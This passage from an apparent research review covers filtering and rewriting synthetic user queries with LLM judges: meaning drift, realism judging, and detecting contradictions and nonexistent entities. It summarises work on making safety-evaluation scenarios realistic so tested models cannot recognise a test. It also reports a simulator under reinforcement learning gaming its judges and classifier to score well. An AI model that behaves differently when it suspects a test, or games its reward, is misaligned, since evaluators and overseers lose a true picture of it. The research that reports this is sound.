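| Different prepositions | 7% / 5% | 2% / 2% |
| Synonyms | 13% / 18% | 9% / 20% |
| Active to passive, or the reverse | 8% / 10% | 21% / 11% |
| Formal style | 0% / 1% | 2% / 4% |
| African American English | 0% / 0% | 0% / 1% |

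Synonyms caused unnatural wording most often. In one paraphrase, a family with "young offspring" needed a "novel lodger". The real rate may be higher, because each failure appears to be counted under only one fault. The annotators often disagreed about synonyms. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.23 for GPT-4o's synonyms and 0.16 for DeepSeek's. Most disputes were about whether a sentence sounded natural.

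Both models did best at formal style, where about nine in ten paraphrases passed every check. A rewriter of user queries has to do the opposite. Formal paraphrases counted as natural if they were fluent and consistently formal, so the "Kindly enumerate" query might well have passed. The study has no category for casual typing, with its fragments and missing punctuation, and therefore doesn't show how well models can produce it.

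### Meaning drift

Meaning drift occurs when rewriting a query changes the request. Changing one preposition can be enough. In one paraphrase that Chataigner and colleagues collected, two people interviewing a candidate "for a software company" became two people interviewing one "from a software company".

Suppose a synthetic query is "I get to Lisbon at 1 a.m. and need a cheap hotel near the station with reception still open." The stored answer recommends a slightly more expensive hotel because its reception never closes. The rewriter shortens the query to "cheap hotel in lisbon near the station?" The new query is realistic, but it leaves out the late arrival, so the answer now seems to ignore the word "cheap" for no reason. A student model trained on the pair learns to recommend more expensive hotels to people who asked for cheap ones.

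Dropping a condition can also repair a query by accident. If the rewriter turns the Porto query into "where should i stay in porto for five nights?", the contradiction with the three-day trip disappears. That is harmless if nobody has written an answer yet. But if the stored answer is a request to clarify whether the trip lasts three days or five nights, it no longer fits the query, and training on the pair teaches the student to question a clear request. The developer also loses a record of how often the generator contradicts itself.

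Examples in *The Coverage Illusion* show that rewriting in a published pipeline can change what a query asks. GPT-5.2's original query, "does impressionism differ fundamentally from earlier European painting styles?", asks for a yes or no with a brief reason. The question version asks what distinguishes impressionism from earlier traditions, which assumes that they differ. The keyword version mentions French painting and the 19th century but drops the comparison. A "yes" stored as the answer to the original query would not answer either rewrite.

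A rewriter can do as much damage by adding information as by omitting it. Some conversations in RODS leave out a number on purpose, and the stored answer is to ask for it. If the rewriter fills in the number, the stored answer becomes wrong, because the student would now be right to do the calculation. In reinforcement learning, the reward would then penalise the student for doing so.

General similarity measures are a weak defence against this. Chataigner and colleagues built an automatic filter that combined a similarity score with checks on naturalness and on the kind of change. People had rejected about a third of the synonym-based paraphrases that the filter kept. It accepted "The family for young kids" as a version of "The family with young kids", since changing one small word barely affects the score. A more direct check is to list the dates, numbers, places and other conditions in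 both versions and compare the lists. If there is a stored answer, the checker should see that too, as it does in RODS and REAL-MM-RAG.

### Judging before or after rewriting

Judging queries first avoids rewriting ones that the filter will discard. But the judge's verdict then applies to the original text. If the rewriter changes the meaning of 5% of queries, which is within the range Chataigner and colleagues found, 5,000 queries in a dataset of 100,000 will no longer mean what they did when the judge approved them. Checking the wording before the rewrite also discards queries that the rewriter could have fixed.

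Judging last means that the judge sees the text that the student will see. The difficulty is that it may not know what the text used to say. The two orders lead to different outcomes for the same queries:

| Query and rewrite | Judge first | Judge last |
|---|---|---|
| "Kindly enumerate" becomes "cheap hotels in lisbon?" | A wording check rejects it before the rewriter can help | The judge accepts it |
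| The Porto query loses "three-day" | The judge rejects the contradiction, if it notices | The judge sees no contradiction and accepts it |
| The late-arrival query loses the arrival time | The judge accepts it, and the change goes unchecked | The judge accepts it unless it can see the original or a stored answer |

It makes sense to check queries both before and after rewriting. A judge can examine need, consistency and existence in the original query, before a fluent rewrite hides any problems. After rewriting, a judge can check whether the wording is natural and every condition is still there. This takes two judge calls for each query that survives the first check. A developer limited to one call should make it after rewriting and give the judge both versions.

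The order matters less if the pipeline writes the answers last, from the final wording of the queries. Drift can still change which needs the dataset covers, but it cannot cause a mismatch between a query and its answer. RODS can't write its answers last because its tool calls come first, and in pipelines like this, every rewrite has to fit an existing answer.

A failed rewrite also needs a fallback. REAL-MM-RAG restored the original question in its training set when the rephrased version failed the meaning check. This keeps the question matched to its answer, but in a filter for user queries it would also keep the artificial wording. That would affect the queries that are hardest to rephrase without changing their meaning, which are likely to be the ones with the most conditions.

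### Revising compared with rejecting

A developer can also generate many versions and keep only the most realistic. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compares this with revision, but for test scenarios rather than training queries. In its safety tests, one model plays the user and simulates the surroundings, and the model being tested should not be able to tell that the situation is artificial.

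For each move in the revised scenarios, the simulating model wrote four drafts. A copy of the tested model criticised anything in each draft that looked like a test, and the simulating model revised the draft in response. The two models repeated the critique and revision once. The tested model then compared the revised drafts in pairs to pick the most realistic one. To measure the result, Ahlqvist and colleagues showed the tested model a finished scenario next to a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. A score of 50% would mean the model could not tell them apart.

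| Tested model | Without revision | With revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

To test selection without revision, the researchers used a similar amount of computing to run longer tests with several branches, then kept the most realistic branch. With Sonnet 4.6, that branch scored 18%, against 28% for revised scenarios on the same subset of tasks. With Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was not clearly better than an ordinary test. The selected branches were three to five times as long as ordinary tests, which may have given the model more clues. But in a separate trial on Sonnet 4.6, repeated revision also improved realism the most, while writing several drafts of each move and keeping the best barely improved it.

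A likely reason is that selection can only find a realistic draft if the simulator sometimes writes one, so it achieves little when all the drafts are equally stiff. It would also achieve little with a generator that always writes "Kindly enumerate".

However, the more often the simulator revised a scenario, the further the scenario strayed from its assigned purpose, a larger-scale form of meaning drift. The problem was worst with GPT-5.5, whose criticisms took the specific purpose into account only about 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. In a trial of ten scenarios, using Opus 4.8 as the critic kept them closer to their purpose. A critic of rewritten queries should likewise be shown what the original query asked for.

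The tested model also served as critic, selector and final judge of realism, so some of the gain may reflect its own preferences. Model judges also tend to favour model-like text. But two other models read the transcripts and found that the tested models voiced suspicion less often during the revised tests, although the change was less clear for GPT-5.5.

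## Can a judge tell a realistic query from an artificial one?

A judge that checks wording must recognise how people type. Four studies from 2026 tested this ability by giving model judges both real user text and artificial text. The judges usually recognised crude imitations but did worse when a strong model had written the text to sound like a user.

### Real text against imitations

Some of the best results for a judge come from Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*. They hid the last user message in each of 1,000 WildChat conversations and had GPT-5 predict it. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, then scored the real and predicted messages separately, from 1 to 5 on each of brevity, informality and information pacing (holding details back instead of giving them all at once).

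Across the 998 usable pairs, the judge gave real messages an average score of 4.07 and reconstructions 2.94. The real message scored higher in 63.2% of pairs, tied in 24.9% and scored lower in 11.8%. With ties broken at random, the judge would pick the real message about 76% of the time. The widest gap, 1.56 points, was in information pacing.

However, the judge only measured three traits on which earlier research had found that models and users differ. It never had to decide whether a person had written the message. "Kindly enumerate economical lodging establishments" would rightly score badly. But a careful, detailed request from a real traveller would also score badly, while any short, blunt synthetic query would score well.

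Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, set a harder test. Three people and three models ranked prompts on political topics by how likely a real person was to have typed them. Each of the 120 sets contained three prompts with the same topic, purpose and political stance:

- a real prompt from public chat logs
- a prompt built from a template, such as "What is your opinion on [X]?"
- a prompt by Claude Opus 4.8, which had seen 20 real prompts on the topic and had instructions to write in a casual, blunt style

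The judges were DeepSeek V4 Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, and they received almost the same guidelines as the people did. Ties were allowed. The table shows how often each kind of prompt came first.

| Purpose of the prompt | Ranked by | Real | Model-written | Template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | People | 39.2% | 36.1% | 24.7% |
| All | Models | 39.5% | 45.0% | 15.5% |
| Help with writing | People | 35.0% | 38.3% | 26.7% |
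| Help with writing | Models | 42.6% | 37.6% | 19.7% |
| Information | People | 40.8% | 38.3% | 20.8% |
| Information | Models | 50.3% | 38.6% | 11.1% |
| Opinions | People | 41.7% | 31.7% | 26.6% |
| Opinions | Models | 25.7% | 58.6% | 15.7% |

People and models both ranked the templates last, and the models did so more decisively. People ranked real and model-written prompts about equally. The models ranked model-written prompts first overall, but only because of the opinion prompts, where they chose the model-written prompt more than twice as often as the real one. They preferred real prompts when the user wanted information. For writing requests, their five-point preference for real prompts could easily be chance, since there were only 40 sets for each purpose and the average ranks were almost identical.

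The models also agreed with one another much more than the people did, scoring 0.65 against 0.21 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The people used ties in 83% of their rankings and the models in 24%. On the opinion prompts the models tended to favour the wrong answer, so their agreement does not guarantee accuracy. The human rankings also have limits. All three people were researchers working on AI-related topics, and one of them recognised the repeated phrases in the templates but decided not to count them against a prompt.

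The guidelines given to the judges may explain part of the models' preference. They listed signs of a real user, such as casual wording, missing context, typos and personal details. Claude, which generated the artificial prompts, was instructed to write in much the same style, while real users had no such instructions. One model-written prompt reads "what would a fair solution even look like that both peoples could actually accept?" One real prompt, "Is mass immigration generally beneficial to the host country?", sounds more like a survey question, and the guidelines listed survey-like phrasing as a sign of an artificial prompt. The same overlap can arise in a training pipeline if one team writes the instructions for both the generator and the judge.

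### Sorting synthetic queries from one another

In a training pipeline, every query the judge reads is synthetic, so it has to separate the more natural ones from the less natural ones. *PQR* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on this from a system that searches for realistic shopping questions to which a shop's AI assistant gives unhelpful answers. To compare the system with four other methods, the researchers had models from the GPT, DeepSeek and Gemini families rate each question's realism from 1 to 5, and averaged the three ratings. The averages had a rank correlation of 0.73 with human ratings, where 1 would mean the same order. Experts also rated 50 questions from each method, as well as real shoppers' questions, on a three-point scale.

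| Source of the questions | Judges' mean (five-point scale) | People's mean (three-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Real shoppers | 4.51 | 2.69 |
| PQR | 3.66 | 2.50 |
| GEPA | 3.81 | 2.24 |
| ACE | 2.66 | 1.66 |
| TAP | 2.31 | 1.55 |
| PAIR | 1.83 | 1.51 |

The judges and the people ranked the sources in the same order except for the two best synthetic ones, where the judges preferred GEPA and the people preferred PQR. This disagreement matters because a developer is more likely to need help choosing between two good generators than between a good one and a bad one. The overall correlation probably comes largely from easier distinctions, such as those involving TAP and PAIR, which are adapted from methods for breaking a model's safety rules.

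The judges preferred GEPA by only 0.15 points. In three of the comparisons that Lu and colleagues report, the real shoppers' questions, apparently the same set each time, averaged 4.51, 4.61 and 4.67. If the judges' scores for identical text can vary by 0.16, a lead of 0.15 is weak evidence of a preference. The human preference for PQR is also uncertain, because it rests on only 50 questions per method. Repetition may also help explain why people and judges disagreed. On one measure, GEPA's vocabulary was 43% less varied than that of real shoppers, while PQR's was 4% more varied. A person rating many questions may tire of the repetition, but a judge that sees one question at a time can't detect it.

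Jeong and colleagues also compared their judge with people, this time on 200 synthetic requests. Six of the 30 participants rated each request. The rank correlation between the judge and the people was 0.80 overall and about as high for brevity, but only 0.44 for informality. The participants also agreed less with one another about informality. The judge was much stricter on this trait, giving the simulator's ordinary requests an average of 1.02 out of 5, while people gave them 2.18. A developer who used human ratings to set this judge's informality threshold would therefore reject far too many requests.

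A request can also score well even when much of it repeats the task description. Jeong and colleagues made the simulator's requests more user-like by steering it, which means adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity as it writes. They derived the pattern from the difference between the model's activity when it took the user's perspective and when it took the assistant's. At one layer of the model, stronger steering raised the judge's score from 1.92 to 3.65, but it also raised a measure of how much of each request repeated the task description from 0.30 to 0.71. At the strongest setting, the requests were extremely short and mostly repeated the task. In a travel dataset, "nightlife trip, low popularity" might score well on this scale because it is brief and informal, even though "low popularity" is wording carried over from the database.

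### Why the results differ

Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) needed a judge to train a user simulator, and they tested one in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, a summary of the user's goal and two conversations, one with a real user and one with a simulated user. They wrote ten versions of the prompt with different worked examples and kept the best. With that prompt, the model picked the real conversation 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because the best of ten prompts was likely partly lucky and the conversations came from a pool of only 50 goals.

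Other judges have done much better. In the safety tests by Ahlqvist and colleagues, the tested models picked the real conversation over an unrevised scenario 86% to 99% of the time. Those models were much stronger than Qwen3.5-9B, and they read long transcripts, which offer more chances to detect something odd. A ten-word hotel query may contain no clue.

The quality of the imitation matters too. GPT-5 had to guess the next message in a conversation, while Claude had real examples and detailed advice on sounding like a user. That may be why one judge separated real messages from imitations fairly well and the others did not. The judges also had different tasks, since one scored three specific traits and the others had to decide where a prompt came from.

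Even with real examples in its prompt, a judge may not reliably tell realistic queries from artificial ones. Gul and colleagues argue that naturalness is a property of a whole collection of conversations, and that a judge can't easily infer it from a few examples or instructions. They report accuracy for only the best of their ten prompts, so it is unclear how much the choice of examples mattered.

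Comparing two texts is usually easier than scoring one, since the judge doesn't need a fixed idea of what a 4 looks like. When the same model scored conversations singly from 1 to 5, its scores were off by 1.2 points on average even with the best prompt. A team with logs can have the judge compare a synthetic query with a real one about a similar need. A team without users can only compare synthetic queries with one another, which shows which is better but not whether either is good enough.

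Asking for several ratings at once can also distort them. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 rate the coherence of news summaries and then, in the same output, their factual consistency. The two ratings correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.32 for human experts. Newer judges may separate the qualities better, but the risk applies to any prompt that checks wording, need, consistency and existence together. A query that sounds natural might be rated too generously on the other three. Separate calls avoid this but cost more.

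These studies differ in too many ways to show how much each factor contributes. But the text can contain clues even when judges do poorly. Gul and colleagues also trained small classifiers, with 395 million parameters, to tell real users from particular simulators using only their messages. On average, the classifiers gave real conversations a 96% probability of being real. The classifier trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's simulated users gave those users' conversations a 0.3% probability. The classifiers' task was easier, because each was trained to detect one simulator, and a whole conversation contains more evidence than one query. They also need real conversations for training.

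### Familiarity bias

One possible cause of judges' mistakes is familiarity bias, a tendency to rate text higher when a language model finds it easy to predict. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity. For a text of $n$ tokens, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p\,(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If a text has four tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, its perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means more predictable text.

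Stureborg and colleagues found that GPT-4 favored news summaries with lower perplexity, meaning more predictable text. Summaries it gave a 2 out of 5 for coherence had an average perplexity of 8.15, compared with 5.34 for those it gave a 5. For human experts, the averages were 6.80 and 6.36. The experts also tended to prefer more predictable summaries, so some of the link probably reflects real quality, but it was much stronger for GPT-4.

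Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked at answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' replies. Most of the models they tested favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. For most of them, it made little difference whether the judge had written the answer. They suggest that judges prefer their own writing because it is more predictable to them, which matters when the generator and the judge are related models. Both studies used models that are now old, and neither tested user queries.

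Familiarity bias could do more harm to queries than to summaries. A good summary is often smooth and predictable, but people type queries in fragments, skip words and mention small places. The query "cheap hotel in lisbon near the train station? getting in late friday" is probably less predictable than "Can you recommend an affordable hotel near the train station in Lisbon?" Both are sound queries, but a judge with this bias would tend to score the second higher. Over thousands of queries, a strict threshold would remove many more of the first kind.

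The 2026 tests suggest that familiarity is only part of the explanation. GPT-5's reconstructions lost to the real messages, although a preference for predictable text should have favored them, especially with a judge from the same family of models. Templates such as "What is your opinion on [X]?" are presumably very predictable too, yet the judges in Chalkidis's study ranked them last. Instructions to look for casual or incomplete wording can apparently outweigh the bias toward familiar text. Familiarity may still have helped the model-written opinion prompts, if Claude's version of casual speech was more predictable than real users' wording. None of these tests measured perplexity, so they can't show how large the effect of familiarity was.

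### Looking human and matching what users send

Typos can easily make a query look human to a judge even if it doesn't resemble what the product's users send. PQR adds typos deliberately, and one of its questions was "How many audo inputs can I utlize a 3.5mm connector?" The misspellings look human, but "utilize" is a stiff word for a shopper in a hurry. If a generator put one typo in every query, each query might pass, but the dataset would be unrealistic because many real users make no typos and some make several.

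The mix of requests can also be wrong even when every query is believable. Of the 295 real prompts Chalkidis found about the Israel–Palestine conflict, 15 asked for help with writing, compared with 150 of the 450 synthetic prompts on the topic. The synthetic set was deliberately split evenly across types of request, and the logs are not a representative sample of real use. But a judge reading one prompt at a time could not notice such a difference, because finding it requires comparing whole sets of queries.

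Real queries can also look artificial. The templates in that study were adapted from real prompts, including "What is your opinion on abortion?" A judge that treats survey-like phrasing as a defect will reject queries like those some people write. A team that has real queries can check for this by running them through the filter.

Gul and colleagues show what can happen when a generator is trained to score well with a judge. They used reinforcement learning to train several versions of their simulator, changing only the reward for sounding natural. They then tested the simulated conversations with three trained detectors. A conversation passed if at least one detector rated it at least as likely to be real as simulated.

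| Reward for sounding natural | Conversations that passed |
|---|---|
| None | 42.0% |
| Judge scores each conversation from 1 to 5 | 14.0% |
| Judge compares it with a real conversation | 24.5% |
| Classifier trained once | 11.3% |
| Classifier retrained every 25 steps | 71.8% |

Rewarding the simulator for scoring well with a judge made it less natural than giving no such reward. Two of the detectors were built in the same way as the classifiers used for training, which may have favoured the retrained classifier. But Pangram, a separate tool for detecting AI-written text, also ranked the retrained classifier first and both judges below no reward. The simulator easily exploited both kinds of fixed target, the judges and the classifier trained only once. That classifier did worst because the simulator found a narrow range of message lengths and turn counts that reliably fooled it.

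A filter puts less pressure on the generator than this, because rejecting a query doesn't change the model that wrote it. The pressure grows if the pipeline regenerates queries until one passes, or uses the judge's feedback to rewrite the generator's instructions, as Lyu and colleagues do. The acceptance rate may then rise because the generator has learned what the judge accepts, without the queries getting any closer to what users type.

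## Can a judge detect contradictions and requests for things that do not exist?

The better judges find most contradictions when prompted to look for them, but they also flag valid requests. Requests for things that do not exist are harder to catch because the query doesn't contain the evidence that they don't exist.

### Unlikely, impossible and non-existent

Judge prompts often combine three questions: whether anyone would need the request, whether its conditions conflict, and whether the thing it asks for exists. The PiKa realism scale, for example, gives one score for both whether anyone would need a request and whether it demands the impossible. Each question needs different evidence. The first depends on what people want, the second on logic and some background facts, and the third on the state of the world on a particular date.

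Research on language models has mostly studied a related distinction between unlikely and impossible events. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses four categories. The table adds travel requests for comparison.

| Category | Example from the study | Similar travel request |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | chilling a drink using ice | a hotel near the station |
| Improbable | chilling a drink using snow | a ground-floor room with space for a harp |
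| Impossible | chilling a drink using fire | a ten-minute walk from Lisbon to Porto |
| Inconceivable | chilling a drink using yesterday | a room with a view of next Tuesday |

Lepori and colleagues classified sentences using models' internal activity rather than asking the models for verdicts. They gave open models of up to 13 billion parameters pairs of sentences from different categories and recorded the activity at the final full stop. They then used the average difference in activity between two categories to classify new sentences. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this worked as well as comparing the probabilities of the sentences, and often much better. The models learned to separate the inconceivable from everything else first, and the improbable from the impossible last, a distinction that young children also find hard.

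A judge may therefore have the relevant information without using it in its verdict. The results are also a reason not to assume that predictable text describes something possible. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) uses a test set that pairs sentences such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", which contain the same words, though only the first is plausible.

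A single likelihood score would not show which kind of fault a query has. In *Shades of Zero* (2025), people could tell impossible events from inconceivable ones, but they rated both as having almost no chance of happening.

Neither the Porto query nor the Reykjavik query fits these categories well. The Porto query combines a three-day trip with a five-night stay, which are each ordinary but incompatible. The Reykjavik query depends on a railway to Iceland, which is physically possible but does not exist. A judge that is good at spotting physically impossible events could still miss both problems.

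Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2024), in *Large Language Models for Psycholinguistic Plausibility Pretesting*, had GPT-4 rate the plausibility of each sentence 20 times on a scale of 1 to 7. When the prompt contained examples similar to the test sentences, its average ratings correlated with human averages at 0.78 to 0.92 across four datasets. The ratings were accurate enough to remove clearly implausible sentences, such as "The shirt had been recently sharpened", but not to establish whether two sentences were equally plausible. Judging the request for a Vienna hotel with an odd number of windows requires a finer distinction than judging the sentence about the shirt. Newer judges may be better at this than GPT-4.

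### Planted contradictions

The most direct evidence on contradictions comes from *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of long instructions for tasks such as writing emails and plans. GPT-4o added conditions to 100 instructions, bringing their average length to 139 words, and then wrote further conditions that contradicted them. One email, for instance, had to have exactly five sentences and also at least ten. Annotators corrected the results and revised any conflict that was open to interpretation, such as "brief" against "150–200 words". Adding one contradiction at a time produced 864 defective instructions of nine kinds. Models were tested on whether they could detect a conflict in each instruction, with the original 100 included as conflict-free cases.

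The benchmark reports F1, a score that combines two kinds of error:

$$F_1 = \frac{2C}{2C + M + W}$$

$C$ is the number of conflicts caught, $M$ the number missed and $W$ the number of sound instructions wrongly flagged. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 91.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 87.3%. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 65.9%, about the same as answering "yes" every time would score.

Developers of filters need to know the two error rates separately, and they can calculate them from the published scores because every comparison includes the same 100 sound instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored 88.5% on five of the nine kinds. Catching all 100 conflicts and flagging 26 sound instructions would give that score (200/226), and the same 26 false alarms also fit its other four scores. The first four rows of the table come from this calculation. The last two come from a separate test in which models were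 prompted to look for conflicts and ask for clarification if they found any.

| Model | Prompt | Conflicts caught | Sound instructions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes or no | 92% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes or no | 86% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | yes or no | 85% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | yes or no | 99% | 26% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | find conflicts and ask | 82% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | find conflicts and ask | 96% | 40% |

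Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed very few conflicts but wrongly flagged about three times as many conflict-free instructions as DeepSeek-R1 did. The prompt mattered as much as the model. When GPT-4o was told to look for conflicts and ask about them, its false alarm rate rose from 13% to 40%.

False alarms matter more when contradictions are rare. Suppose 500 of 10,000 synthetic queries contradict themselves. A filter with DeepSeek-R1's error rates would catch about 460 of them and reject 760 sound queries. One with Claude Sonnet 4.5's error rates would catch about 493 and reject 2,470 sound queries. Most of the queries either filter rejected would be sound.

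Error rates on travel queries could be quite different from those on the benchmark. A ten-word hotel query has fewer conditions for a judge to misread than a 139-word instruction. But the benchmark's contradictions were made obvious on purpose, while a generator's accidental ones may be subtle. Larger models also found conflicts more easily when an instruction contained several, so a single contradiction is the hardest to detect. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

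Most models had more trouble detecting conflicts between different kinds of condition than between conditions of the same kind. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 95 of 100 conflicts between two required phrases, but only 47 of 100 between a keyword and a phrase. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught all 200. The Porto query is probably an easy case, because both conditions concern the length of the stay. A request for a direct flight with an afternoon in Madrid on the way might be harder, because the conflict depends on the fact that a direct flight leaves no time for sightseeing.

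Judges may also have trouble with negation. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* found that pre-trained models often failed tests of negation and of mutually exclusive statements. But those tests measured which words the models predicted next, and a judge that reasons before giving its verdict may do better.

A strict definition of contradiction might reduce false alarms. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) includes a prompt for creating conflicts that defines a new instruction as conflicting only if it is "impossible to satisfy simultaneously with the original". The prompt also excludes conditions that are too vague to have a clear opposite. By this definition, a request for a room that is "cheap" and "near the station" is not contradictory, even if such a room is hard to find.

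### Why attempting an answer is a poor test

Models often detect a conflict when asked about it but do not mention it when answering, so a developer cannot rely on the model that writes the answers to replace a separate check. When an instruction contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o answered without mentioning them 97.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed them out in 45% of cases, usually by asking for clarification.

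Models also often don't point out contradictions between documents. Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseRAG*, gave 13 models business questions along with documents that disagreed. The best model pointed out the disagreement 44.3% of the time, and GPT-4.1 only 18.5%. All 13 did better on questions that came with explicit instructions for handling such conflicts. Those were different questions, though, so the instructions may not explain the whole gain. Even so, a pipeline should ask the judge about contradictions directly, in a separate call.

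### The 71% in DKL

In *DKL*, a Llama 3.1 70B judge removed about 71% of the ill-formed question-answer pairs. A pair was ill-formed if its question or answer was vague, incomplete or impossible to understand without its source. For example, one rejected question referred to "the second volume to be mapped to the hostcluster" without identifying the system. Most of the ill-formed pairs did not involve contradictions or invented things. The 71% figure is based on only 24 ill-formed pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 85%.

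The human labels also allow a rough estimate of how often the judge rejected sound pairs. People found 18% of the sampled pairs from one technical book ill-formed and 30% from another, while the judge dropped 26% and 32% of the full sets. If the judge caught 71% of the ill-formed pairs in each set, it also dropped about 17% of the sound pairs from the first book and 15% from the second. The judge saw each question and its answer but not the book, so it had to assess accuracy from memory.

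### Sound queries that look impossible

Some consistent queries look contradictory to a judge that lacks a background fact or fails to apply it. One example is "my flight leaves tokyo monday 9pm and lands in honolulu monday 9am, can i check in early?" These times are possible because Honolulu is 19 hours behind Tokyo. When the plane leaves, it is 2 a.m. on Monday in Honolulu, and a seven-hour flight lands at 9 a.m. If the judge ignores the time difference, the flight appears to land 12 hours before it takes off.

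Listing the conditions helps a judge catch the Porto query, but it can make this mistake more likely, because "leaves Monday 9pm" and "lands Monday 9am" look even more contradictory side by side. A better instruction is to convert times to one time zone before comparing them. More generally, the judge could state which fact would make the conditions compatible and then check that fact. Asking only for a possible explanation would be too lenient, because a model can nearly always invent one.

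A judge can also mistake something new for something invented. If a hotel opened after the judge's training data was collected, the judge may treat a query about it as a request for something that does not exist. This is less likely when the generator's knowledge is equally outdated, because the generator will seldom mention the hotel. The risk grows when developers give a current catalogue to the generator but not to the judge. The filter then removes queries about the newest items, which the student model is also least likely to know about.

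A judge may also make the opposite mistake and accept a query about a hotel that has closed or a route that no longer runs, because both existed when its training data was collected. Giving the judge today's date may make it more cautious about recent things, but does not give it information about what has changed.

Obscure places, such as small villages, cause a similar problem. Suppose a set of queries names 1,000 places, 20 of them invented, and the judge recognises 90% of the real places and none of the invented ones. Rejecting every place it doesn't recognise would remove 98 real places and 20 invented ones, or about five real places for every invented one.

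A rule that admits only well-known entities, like the one in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, causes this loss by design. It would also let the Reykjavik query through, because London and Reykjavik are both well known, even though no railway connects them.

### Checks that rely less on the judge's opinion

A program can extract the names in a query, search for them in a catalogue, a timetable or on the web, and give the results to the judge. The search has to check how the named things are related as well as whether they exist. A catalogue of cities would confirm that London and Reykjavik exist, but only a timetable would show that no train connects them. The search can also miss a real place because the user misspelled it, or find a fictional one on a fan site.

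Catalogues also have gaps, and a judge may rely on them too much. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested judges on the similar task of spotting answers that cited a document after a newer one had replaced it. The judges received the documents and a record of which had replaced which, but the record was missing half of the links. They tended to defer to the incomplete record, though the study does not claim that judges in general do so. In a travel filter, a judge could likewise reject a query about a real guesthouse because it is not in the catalogue, even when the query's source document describes it. A missing entry should therefore lead to another search or an "unsure", not an automatic rejection.

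**Testing whether the question can be solved.** *OpenSeeker* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2026) generated training questions for search agents from linked web pages. It kept a question only if a strong model failed to answer it from memory but reached the stored answer when given the source material. The first condition selects for difficulty, so it would be a mistake in a filter for everyday queries. The second can reveal broken questions, because a model with all the relevant facts should be able to find the answer.

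But a question can be solvable and still contain a false assumption. "Which country does the direct train from London to Reykjavik arrive in?" has an obvious answer, Iceland, even though there is no such train. A model may also ignore one contradictory clue and reach the stored answer from the others. The test also needs a single correct answer, which a request for a cheap hotel in Lisbon does not have.

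In *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a pipeline that creates test inputs for programming problems, a model writes a short program to check each input instead of judging its validity directly. The program tests the input against the problem's rules, including number ranges and logical constraints, and the pipeline discards any input that fails. For travel queries, a similar program could check that the number of nights fits the length of the trip. It would reject the Porto query every time, however naturally the query was worded.

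Programming inputs already have a fixed format, whereas a model would first have to extract the dates and numbers from a travel query. If the model fails to extract "three-day", the program has nothing to compare with the five nights. A mistake in the program also affects every query it checks. If it compares local times without accounting for time zones, it will reject every flight like the one from Tokyo to Honolulu. Conditions such as "quiet" or "good for kids" are difficult to check this way.

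The judge in *GRACE* works through the statute before it reads the answer's conclusion. It also flags questions whose scenarios contradict themselves or that the supplied text cannot settle. Before the judging step, the model that writes the answers must indicate whether the statute and the stated facts are sufficient. Some questions deliberately leave out a crucial fact, and the model's input does not identify which ones. A judge filtering travel queries could list the direct trains from London using the timetable before it reads a query that assumes there is one to Reykjavik.

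This method depends on the judge seeing a complete source. *GRACE* splits long statutes into parts, so a definition or exception may be in a part that the judge doesn't see. Likewise, if the source is one rail company's timetable, another company's trains would look invented. The researchers asked a legal expert to review some of the examples, but the review was not finished in time, so it cannot show how often the judge's flags were right.

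*EnterpriseRAG* combines real business queries with an average of 8.4 conditions each, such as a required format or a rule about citing sources. A model receives the conditions as a numbered list, indicates whether any conflict, and returns the numbers of a set without conflicts. Another prompt then produces separate scores for logical consistency, feasibility and realism, and experts review the finished instructions.

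A judge that considers the whole list of conditions at once can find conflicts that comparing them in pairs would miss. Suppose a traveller wants to arrive at a restaurant after 6 p.m., leave before 9 p.m. and have a four-hour dinner. The restaurant visit can meet any two of these conditions but not all three. The method still depends on a complete list, and the list may omit conditions that the query only implies.

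Removing a condition also changes the request, so the query may no longer fit a stored answer, as can happen with a careless rewrite. In the Porto query, dropping either "three-day" or "five nights" resolves the conflict, but dropping "three-day" leaves a request for a longer stay.

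## How do the judge's errors enter the training data unnoticed?

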